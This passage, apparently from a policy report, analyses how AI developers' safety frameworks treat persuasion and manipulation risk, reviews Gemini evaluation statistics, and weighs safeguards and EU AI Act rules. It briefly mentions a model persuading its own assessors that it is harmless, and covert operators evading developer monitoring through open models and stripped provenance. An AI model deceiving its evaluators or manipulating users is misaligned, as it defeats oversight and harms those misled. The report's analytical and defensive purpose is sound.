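Neither criterion explains why persuasion didn't become a "Research Category". OpenAI created this category in the same revision for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. It included nuclear and radiological risks, although it says researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. Persuasion is much easier to study, and thousands of people have already taken part in experiments on it. OpenAI may have judged that persuasion couldn't cause severe harm, but it did not say so. The framework still covers one form of persuasion, because the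 Research Category for long-range autonomy includes a model's ability to deceive people as a step in a larger attack.

### A partial return

By May 2026 persuasion had returned as a risk category in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, together with cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control. Its main examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and keeps the Preparedness Framework alongside it. Regulation seems to have done more than new evidence to bring the category back, since OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory.

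The threshold for severe harm is also much lower. A single incident qualifies if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. In the fraud example, causing $1 billion in damage would take 200,000 victims, or 40% of the conversations, which would be an extraordinary success rate but is no longer impossible.

The other parts are missing. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But it judges this partly by reviewing the tiers, so it is unclear what finding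 about manipulation would stop a release.

### Google DeepMind's critical level

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for manipulation, a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against it. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026, version 3.1), a model reaches this level if talking to it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if this would reasonably lead to additional expected harm at severe scale.

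This definition excludes changing only a few people's minds, which isn't systematic, and changing opinions without changing behaviour. The context must be one the company has identified as high-stakes. "Additional" means beyond what would happen without generative AI, so a model that only matches a human fraudster adds nothing unless it is cheaper or reaches more people. The definition doesn't specify how large the change must be or how many people it must affect. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

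Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below the CCL, meant to warn the company before a model reaches the CCL. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the CCL, the company must write and approve a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. The company can take into account whether other public models are equally capable and less protected. For persuasion, that condition may be easy to meet, since the levers study made a small open model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from a few months earlier.

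In April 2026 Google DeepMind also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. They apply to weapons and to AI systems that might escape human control. There is no such level for manipulation, though the company says it may add others. A model that could cause significant but not severe harm by manipulating people would therefore cross no threshold except possibly the alert threshold.

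Google DeepMind's framework recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation level, because harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI made a similar case for leaving persuasion out of its framework. Google DeepMind used the argument to set the level of security but still tested for the capability, which shows that a developer can accept the argument and keep measuring.

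Both companies' frameworks mainly address people who misuse a model. Google DeepMind's manipulation level belongs to its misuse category, and OpenAI's examples are mostly organised campaigns. Neither framework has an obvious place for an assistant that flatters its users or gradually makes them dependent, or for one that its own supplier has biased. Google DeepMind says background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by insiders, but these would not help if the company's leaders ordered the bias.

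### The Gemini 3 Pro decision

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) contains the first full assessment under the new level. The company started from the harms listed by El-Sayed and colleagues and set aside process harm, because the framework focuses on outcomes. It then chose the high-risk subjects where its experts thought severe harm was least unlikely.

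Next it ran an experiment with 610 people in the UK, similar in design to the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, that compared the models with static cards. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures of belief and behaviour. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results did not come near the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CCL.

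The comparison between the models is the weaker part of this reasoning. The report gives 421 people for the persuasive chats and 189 for the cards. Even if each model had talked to all 421, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 10 percentage points or more. If the two models shared the 421, the difference would have had to be about 14 points. Smaller gains could also add up across generations, since three successive models could each be five points more persuasive than the last, a total gain of 15 points, without any comparison reaching significance.

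A fixed alert threshold would catch such a build-up, because it compares each model with the same line instead of with its predecessor. But readers can't check this for manipulation. They know that the experiment's result fell short of the threshold, but neither the report's section on manipulation nor Google DeepMind's later model cards give the threshold's value. The same report is much more open about cyber attacks, and outsiders can dispute each step of its argument. Gemini 3 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. The company then tested it on 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none of them, so the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

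Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when only helping a simulated user decide. The increase did not count towards the threshold, which depends mainly on efficacy. A model can therefore become more manipulative without approaching the CCL, provided that it doesn't become more effective. The company said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look for ways to reduce it.

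External testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. But FAR.AI got Gemini 3 Pro to argue for nearly all of the harmful positions in its test. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI's test consisted entirely of requests to promote crimes, which will produce more bad replies than a broad set of prompts, and the two groups used different criteria. Both tests measure the model's willingness to produce harmful content, so neither can show whether it is persuasive enough to reach the CCL.

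### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind has since cleared several more models, two of them on the strength of earlier results.

| Model | Date | Basis for the decision on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Experiment with 610 people |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Results for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | New evaluation, with odds up to 3.6 times those of the comparison group |
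| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Human studies of one-to-one conversations |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash |

The 3.6 comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which gives the same maximum for Gemini 3 Pro. It is an odds ratio for a change of belief. If 30% of people in the comparison group changed their view, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 61% did so after talking to the model. If only 10% of the comparison group changed, it would mean 29%. Many readers would call either change "substantial", a word used in the CCL's definition. Google DeepMind may reasonably answer that the change must also lead to severe harm, but it hasn't said how large an effect would be enough, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 3.6 is close to the threshold. The figure is also the highest of several measures, which makes it more likely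 that chance inflated it.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) notes that the company's test conditions may not bring out everything a model can do, and that people could misuse the model on a large scale without safeguards. This is a sensible caution for any laboratory result. The card reports new safeguards for weapons and cyber attacks, but for manipulation, only that the company continues to develop its safeguards.

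Relying on an older model's results saves time and is reasonable when little has changed. For persuasion, however, overall capability can be a misleading measure of change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* justifies relying on older results on the grounds that Gemini 3 Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that is weaker overall may be more persuasive, as GPT-4o was when the levers study compared it with the much larger GPT-4.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a more relevant justification, saying that the company looked for material increases in the specific areas that the framework covers. It does not say whether the company tested the new model on people.

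### Other developers

When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, Mowshowitz complained that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons.

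xAI, the developer of Grok, moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divided risks into two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had a separate assessment of harmful manipulation, next to those for weapons and cybersecurity, under a newer framework.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has included persuasion and manipulation since at least July 2025, when its risk report covered them as one of seven areas. The report uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risks. Most of the models in it had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, which calls for stronger safeguards, but none had crossed the red line. Google DeepMind has never reported a model past its own early warning for manipulation. The two developers used different tests, so their results don't contradict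 each other, but they do show how much the conclusion depends on which developer sets the threshold.

The next table compares the frameworks for which all four parts are clear enough to judge.

| Framework | Severe harm | Threshold for persuasion | Test before release | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | High and Critical | Ratings of arguments, games between models | No release at High, no further training at Critical |
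| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None required | None in the framework |
| OpenAI, by May 2026 | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | None | None required | Monitoring after release |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Severe scale", with no figure in the definition of the level | One exploratory level and an unpublished alert threshold | Experiments with people | Response plan, then a safety case |

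None of these frameworks has a public threshold that outsiders could compare with a test result. Google DeepMind's comes closest, and the company could supply most of what is missing by publishing one number and the reasoning behind it.

### Arguments for leaving persuasion out

The best argument for OpenAI's position is that a model's persuasiveness is only one of several things that determine the harm. In the earlier fraud example, $1 billion in losses required payments in 40% of conversations. If the fraudster sends ten times as many messages and gets the same reply rate, payments in 4% of conversations are enough, which is the rate the example assumed for an ordinary scam. A tenfold increase in reach therefore does as much damage as a tenfold increase in persuasiveness, but a developer can't measure reach by testing a model. It can see some of that reach by monitoring how customers use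 the model, as OpenAI prefers to do.

Tests before release also predict real effects poorly. Estimates of how many lasting votes Vector's chatbots won varied by a factor of about 100, even though they started from a large experiment and a known number of conversations. Nobody knows what score on an opinion scale would show that a model can swing a national election, whereas biologists can at least identify which step of making a weapon a novice cannot do alone.

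It is also unclear what a developer should do after a model crosses the threshold. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen and lose little that most customers want. But models persuade people largely by supplying relevant information quickly, which is also why people find them useful. General safeguards against persuasion would make a model worse at explaining a vaccine or a tax form. A developer can instead restrict particular uses, such as fake accounts or political campaigns, but it doesn't need to know exactly how persuasive the model is to do that.

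These arguments are strong reasons against a rule that would automatically stop a release, but weaker reasons for OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from the framework.

### Arguments for tracking it

Mowshowitz agrees that many persuasion problems need a response from society and that other teams can deal with the moderate ones. His objection concerns models at the High and Critical levels of the 2023 scale. If a model could get almost anyone to act against their interests, he argues, no response by society would be enough, even one prepared in advance. Such a model would also be unusually hard to assess, because it might persuade the assessors, or other AI systems, that it was harmless.

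Nothing published so far suggests that a model is near that level. In the expert study, about half of the people who had opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to AI, and most of the effect had faded after several months. Mowshowitz does not see this as a reason to wait, because such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems. He wanted persuasion to remain at least a Research Category. He also regretted the loss of the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI had dropped because they had no practical effect on its decisions. Those levels had let outsiders follow a model's progress.

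Events since April 2025 partly support the worry about missing warnings. In the following year, researchers at a government institute and universities found that commercial models could outperform champion debaters and professional fundraisers. This warning came when the models were already on sale. Outside researchers can continue this work, but they usually can't test a model before its release, and they don't always know when a developer has changed it.

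OpenAI's appeal to society also weakens its own position to some extent, because if the remedy has to come from society, the developer has more reason to measure how persuasive its models are and publish the results. Election officials, banks and schools can prepare for more persuasive models only if they have this information, and the developer is in the best position to obtain it before release.

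The disagreement depends partly on how quickly persuasive ability will grow. If each generation of models gains a few points, people have time to catch most problems through monitoring, outside experiments and ordinary political debate. If a new training method produced a sudden jump, only a test before release would give any warning. The known improvements have been gradual, but the 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o came from changes in post-training that outsiders could not see, and nobody announced it as an increase in persuasiveness.

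In other risk areas, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have a rule that they may treat a model as having reached a threshold if they can't rule out that it has. Applying this rule strictly to persuasion could hold back a model merely because an experiment was too small. That would be excessive while nobody can say what effect size would lead to severe harm. A more proportionate policy would be to treat persuasion as a capability under study, without an automatic stop. For each major model, the developer would run the same experiment with the same subjects and comparison group, large enough to detect a change of about five points, and publish the effect with its confidence interval. Comparing two models this way takes about 1,600 people per model, which is within reach of a company that has already run studies with more than 10,000.

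## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

To reduce the harm a persuasive model can do, someone has to act on the model, the customer who uses it to reach other people, the channel that carries the text, or the audience. Measuring how persuasive the model is does not by itself reduce the harm. The table matches each kind of action to the scenarios described earlier.

| Acts on | Examples | Scenarios it suits | How it fails |
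|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Rules of behaviour, refusals, training for accuracy | Fraud, radicalisation, flattery | People can modify open models, and a supplier can tilt its own |
| Customer | Bans on campaigning, account monitoring | Campaigns and covert operations that rent a model | The customer moves to an open model |
| Channel | Identity checks, limits on automated accounts, provenance | Covert operations | Operators buy or steal real people's accounts |
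| Audience | Labels, warnings, opposing arguments | Open campaigns, tilted assistants | Dishonest operators leave the notice out, or people ignore it |

### Rules, refusals and training

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, rules out their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It also ranks OpenAI's root rules first, then its system-level rules, then instructions from a product's developer, and then those from the user. A campaign's vendor can therefore set a chatbot's tone and subject but has no authority to override a root rule. The version summarised in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also prohibited facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

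A model can't enforce a rule about scale by itself, because its input is a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that nothing a model receives through its developer interface shows whether there is a separate end user. A request for a warm message to a worried voter reads the same whether it comes from a student or from a program that will send three million texts.

Models also break rules that they could follow. OpenAI admits that its products do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is now old, so the audit is more useful as a method that outsiders can repeat than for its scores.

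Developers' own tests give higher scores. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election prompts in a test, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Even with no failures in 300 harmful prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, an operator who tried 20 times would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

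Refusals still matter because some models can now do much of the work of an influence campaign. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. The models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction.

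#### Fewer tactics, better facts

El-Sayed and colleagues proposed other ways to reduce manipulation, including prompts that ask for non-manipulative text, classifiers that detect manipulation, and training on human feedback. The best evidence on prompting is from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The model used far fewer manipulative tactics when the prompt didn't ask for them, but its effect on policy views didn't differ significantly. Prompting can therefore reduce process harm without clearly reducing outcome harm.

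Training can make a model less safe even when the data is factual. In *Emergent Persuasion*, a small model became more willing to argue for harmful positions after training only on factual arguments. The researchers had removed all the deceptive ones. A developer who removes lies from a sales assistant's training data therefore can't assume that the assistant is safe.

Accuracy is a more promising target because listeners rarely notice false claims. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend mostly on those who build and deploy it. But an accuracy rule restricts a persuader only when the facts are against its position. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it reduced it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less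 persuasive when it argued for the theories. Both sides of a housing policy dispute have plenty of true facts to cite, so a campaign chatbot could follow the same instruction and still be persuasive and one-sided.

Developers could also limit how much a chatbot writes. In the expert study, the limits that removed AI's lead over coached debaters also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each. They also made the AI seem 7.5 points more human. A general limit would therefore make chatbots less informative and easier to mistake for people.

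#### A reduction of 62% in a model's opinions

Liu and colleagues report that the training described earlier, which made a small model harder for other models to persuade, cut "opinion-shift scores" by up to 62.36%. They trained the model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to defend its position, first on 9,566 records of human behaviour and then through practice against a persuading model. When eight models then tried to persuade it, its average shift was 1.34, compared with a reported 3.56 before training. (The eight scores listed for the untrained model average about 3.3, which would make the reduction about 60%.) For a larger Qwen model, the reduction was 48.94%.

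The experiment had no human audience, and the training did not change the eight persuaders. The training might help an AI purchasing agent resist a seller's chatbot, but it would not protect a voter who talked to one of those persuaders.

### Rules for customers, and how developers enforce them

OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people, and it has a much broader ban on campaigning. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bar customers from running a public campaign chatbot, automating campaign texts, or using the company's tools to decide which voter should get which message. Messages tailored to segments of voters break the rules even if a person reviews each one. A campaign may still use the tools for internal memos, research and drafts of a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the limits are meant to give society time to adapt.

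Anthropic has moved away from a ban of this kind. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) described a prohibition on all campaigning and lobbying. By April 2026, Anthropic considered requests to create campaign content legitimate, but still banned deceptive campaigns and fake content meant to influence politics. A chatbot like the one Ace Parsi's campaign uses, which tells voters that it is AI, would break OpenAI's rules but perhaps not Anthropic's.

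OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce because bulk messaging shows up in account data, whereas someone has to read the messages to judge whether a campaign is deceptive. But it also blocks a larger amount of honest speech. Anthropic's rule targets deception more directly but requires more judgement to apply.

Both companies monitor how customers use their models, and Anthropic describes a combination of automated classifiers and human investigators. Monitoring can detect patterns that aren't visible in a single conversation, such as one customer writing comments for a hundred personas. It can also uncover operations that refusals don't stop. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit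 status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which gave investigators evidence about operations that were already under way.

#### Why open models escape

When someone runs an open model on their own computers, its developer cannot monitor conversations or close accounts. Users can also write their own system prompt and train the model to stop refusing requests.

An early case shows how easily a customer can switch tools. In January 2024, OpenAI barred the start-up Delphi, which had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group supporting him. According to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, the group reportedly planned to try again with an open-source alternative.

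Open models are also widely used. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that open models processed about a third of its text in late 2025. This doesn't include models that people run privately. Companies that host open models could monitor their customers, but an operator with its own hardware would avoid that monitoring too. Bans by developers therefore work best against customers who want convenience or care about their reputation. A well-funded covert operation loses some quality and time by switching to an open model, though the levers study suggests that the loss of persuasiveness can be small.

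### Accounts and provenance

A platform can act against a network of accounts without knowing which model wrote its posts. Identity checks make each account more expensive, and limits on automated posting force the operator to use more accounts. Suppose an operation needs 1,000 accounts and checks raise the price of each from $1 to $20. The extra $19,000 might stop an amateur but would be unlikely to stop a government. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to limit how many people persuasive AI can reach, but they didn't test this. Strict checks also expose dissidents and abuse victims with good reasons to hide their names.

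A platform should probably concentrate on accounts that already have an audience, because removing one popular account may do more good than removing a hundred new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

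Provenance systems record where a piece of content came from. The C2PA standard attaches signed information to a file, so software can check who made it and whether anyone has altered it. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the content itself. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company uses both for images, because a watermark can survive a screenshot that strips the signed information.

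Plain text is harder to trace, because anyone who copies a paragraph into a message leaves the signed file behind. A developer can watermark text by making the model slightly prefer certain words, which a detector then counts, but short messages contain too few words for a reliable count. Suppose the preferred words make up 50% of ordinary text and 70% of watermarked text. A watermarked comment of 30 words would contain about 21 of them, but a filter that flagged every comment with 21 or more would also wrongly flag about 21,000 of every million human comments of that length. At 300 words, with the threshold raised in proportion, such errors would almost disappear. However, paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the signal, and an operator with an open model can leave the watermark out.

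### Labels, warnings and live advice

Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote the text. Recent experiments have tested whether knowing this protects readers, with fairly clear results.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed people policy messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or unlabelled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Participants saw either no notice, an AI label, or the label with a card that quoted the bot's instructions, including one to hide its aim. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning said that chatbots can have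 motives beyond giving accurate information and that someone may have prompted them to persuade.

Two other experiments alerted people during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim, and some of them saw the model's tactics and incentives flagged in the chat window. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave some of their 120 participants a second model that followed the conversation and advised them privately.

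| What people saw | Effect without it | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a written message (Gallegos and colleagues) | 9.7 points on average, all groups together | No significant difference |
| AI label in a chat (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| AI label plus the bot's purpose and instructions (same study) | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Short warning before a chat (Orchinik and Rand) | Varied by topic | 48% less change |
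| Tactics and hidden incentives flagged in the chat (Smith and colleagues) | Not comparable in points | 78% less change |
| Private advice from a second model (Wachowiak and colleagues) | 65.4% of decisions steered | 30.4% |

#### Informing people without protecting them

In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, 94.6% of those who saw an AI label believed it, and in the chat experiment 97.8% remembered it, but neither label measurably reduced persuasion. In the chat experiment, the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98% of people in every group of that experiment, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label.

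Some earlier studies found that labelling a message as AI-written weakened it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an AI's argument lower and still shift their views towards its conclusion.

Labels are still worth having. A voter who confides in a chatbot has a right to know that it is an AI, whether or not knowing changes her vote. Labels may also have more effect in a social media feed, where readers could otherwise mistake a hundred fake accounts for a hundred people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that their results do not cover this case.

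#### Why a stated purpose works better

A card disclosing the bot's purpose roughly halved its persuasive effect, probably because it gave people a reason to argue back. Those who saw the card reported more counterarguing and a stronger sense of manipulation, but not significantly more anger. They also didn't leave the conversation early, though real voters could. The card disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Disclosure might reduce the effect less if a campaign hadn't instructed its chatbot to conceal anything.

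Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that people don't need such detail. In their second experiment, the effect of a general warning did not differ significantly from that of a warning that also revealed which side the AI would argue for. The warning reduced the measured change in people's views by a pooled 48% (interval 37% to 59%), but these results have not yet been peer reviewed. The AI usually argued against people's starting view, and people who give extreme ratings tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, so some of the measured change was probably not persuasion. The warning may therefore have reduced persuasion itself by more than 48%.

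A fraudster won't provide any of these notices, and a supplier that secretly biases its assistant has no reason to either. A general warning avoids part of this problem because a school, a phone company or an election office can give it. It resembles an older method sometimes called inoculation, in which people study a weakened example of a misleading technique before they encounter a real one. But Orchinik and Rand showed their warning just before the chat, so their result does not establish that a lesson would still protect people weeks later. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

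Opposing arguments can work even after someone has been persuaded. In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, a second conversation that corrected the claims reversed the conspiracy beliefs that the first had created. But it is hard to get a correction to someone who had the first conversation in private and doesn't think anything needs correcting.

### What it costs to block persuasion

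The case for protecting some AI persuasion rests largely on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024). About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The model persuaded people with facts suited to each person, which is also how a campaign chatbot wins votes. A developer that trained its models never to change anyone's mind would lose this benefit, along with much health advice and any effective appeal for charity.

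A 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues found that such dialogues work about as well when people think they are talking to a human, so labelling them as AI probably does little to weaken their effect. But GPT-4o has also succeeded at promoting conspiracy theories, which shows that dialogue does not inherently move people towards the truth. The benefit therefore depends on keeping what the AI says accurate.

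Warnings may have worse side effects than labels. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally (a loss of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 0.7). They did not test whether it also weakens helpful persuasion, and they call for research on this. In an earlier study, warnings of political bias made chatbots 23% to 28% less effective at correcting misconceptions, which gives some reason for concern. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned the bot's purpose thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Campaigns for good causes might face the same reaction, for example if a health department openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination.

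The downside of false alarms is easiest to see in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, because half of each participant's conversations were with an honest assistant. In those conversations, people made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often when the second model was monitoring. In conversations about hiring, the second model often misclassified a fair comparison of candidates as steering. Some of the other wrong choices were harmless, such as offering a coding assistant a single file instead of a whole folder.

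The value of this safeguard depends on how common manipulation is. If one assistant in 100 has a hidden aim, the second model would prevent 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones in 10,000 conversations. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the safeguard does more good than harm only when more than about one conversation in five involves an assistant with a hidden aim. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a spoiled one, the threshold falls to one in 42. Such a monitor therefore makes sense for an unsolicited investment offer, but not for every question people ask an assistant.

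Smith and colleagues' 78% figure doesn't measure this drawback, because every model in their experiment was manipulative. In their preliminary interviews, people found a permanent panel listing every tactic overwhelming and rarely used it, while short tags under the messages held their attention.

Bans on using commercial AI models for political campaigning hurt small campaigns more than large ones. A large campaign that loses access can pay a vendor to set up an open model, but a candidate for a transit board probably can't. The ban may therefore widen the advantage of better-funded campaigns, which cheap AI would otherwise have narrowed.

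### Safeguards for a campaign chatbot

An open campaign can be identified and contacted, and it wants to avoid scandal, so an assessor can ask it to cooperate. The most useful safeguard is to tell the voter plainly, in the first message and again during long conversations, that she is texting with an AI instructed to win her support for the candidate. The vendor should also check the bot's factual claims, especially those about the opponent, forbid it to invent personal experiences, and keep prompts and transcripts for an auditor. A length limit would be a poor choice here because it would deny voters information they had asked for.

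To check that the statement works, the vendor can randomly assign people who reply to see either the full statement or only an AI label, then survey them about the candidate, the facts and what they think the bot was for. Judging by the precision that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved, detecting a difference of two points would take about 1,500 completed surveys per group. Vector's 35,000 conversations would be enough if about one person in 12 completed the survey, but Parsi's 400 would be too few. The vendor should also count how many people in each group stop replying, because voters who leave after reading the statement will be missing from the surveys.

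Campaigns have little reason to adopt a notice that could halve their effect and make voters think worse of them. A vendor could also state a false purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Safeguards for a covert network

A covert operator will ignore any duty to disclose, strip out provenance data and use an open model if necessary. The best choice is to combine monitoring by developers with action by platforms against coordinated accounts, and for developers and platforms to share what they find. Refusals make the operator's work somewhat harder. Public warnings are worth adding for people the accounts reach before anyone detects them.

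The number of accounts removed is a poor measure of success, because it rises both when detection improves and when the network grows. Platforms should instead report how many real people saw the posts before removal, how long detection took, and how quickly the operator came back. They should also report how many accounts they restored after an appeal, as a rough estimate of how many they removed by mistake. Developers' figures should be checked against platform data, since a fall in detected misuse at OpenAI or Anthropic could just mean that operators have moved to open models.

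A platform can estimate what share of covert accounts it misses by letting an independent team run harmless test accounts that behave like a covert network but talk only to one another. If moderators who don't know about the test remove 30 of the 50 test accounts within a month, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. The team should repeat the test with new tactics, because a rate measured on last year's accounts may not apply to this year's.

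## Applying the law to AI persuasion

Few campaigns will volunteer a notice that makes their own chatbot less persuasive, so whether voters see one depends largely on the law. Applying the law to AI persuasion means answering four questions. Is the practice forbidden? If not, must anyone disclose that a machine is writing? Must the developer of the underlying model assess the risk? Who can enforce these duties? The question of prohibition comes first because labelling a banned practice does not make it lawful, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also state.

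### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned two forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, but only if several conditions hold together, as the German regulator notes in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

- The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
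- The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that poses as a pensioner's grandson and persuades the pensioner to hand over his savings meets every condition. If a campaign chatbot wins someone's vote with a fair argument, the conditions are not all met, because the chatbot uses no manipulative or deceptive technique.

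Materially distorting behaviour means more than changing it. A voter who changes her mind after reading 30 relevant facts may be better able to decide, so a large persuasive effect in an experiment does not prove distortion. An investigator would want to compare people randomly given the system with or without the suspect technique, and to test what each group understood. A company could also use such experiments in its defence. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, manipulative tactics made no clear difference to policy views. Internal documents may show that a designer meant to distort behaviour, but the investigator still has to connect the technique to a decision and the decision to a harm.

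The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The ban could therefore cover an assistant that learned in training to flatter its users. But the word "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required. These readings are easiest to reconcile if a designer must choose the technique deliberately but need not intend the harm. On that reading, flattery that no one chose is borderline until a developer learns of it and keeps it.

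The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect, in particular on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. This list does not include effects on voting. The phrase "in particular" leaves the list open, so a regulator could argue that a manipulated election harms a group of people, but the listed harms give that argument little support. The preamble also states that harm can accumulate over time, which matters for companion chatbots. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation under the preamble.

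Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the system need not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A seller whose chatbot picks out people in heavy debt and offers them ruinous loans could break this rule even if everything the chatbot says is accurate. Loneliness is not a listed ground, but a lonely person may be covered because of age or disability.

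### Disclosure in the EU

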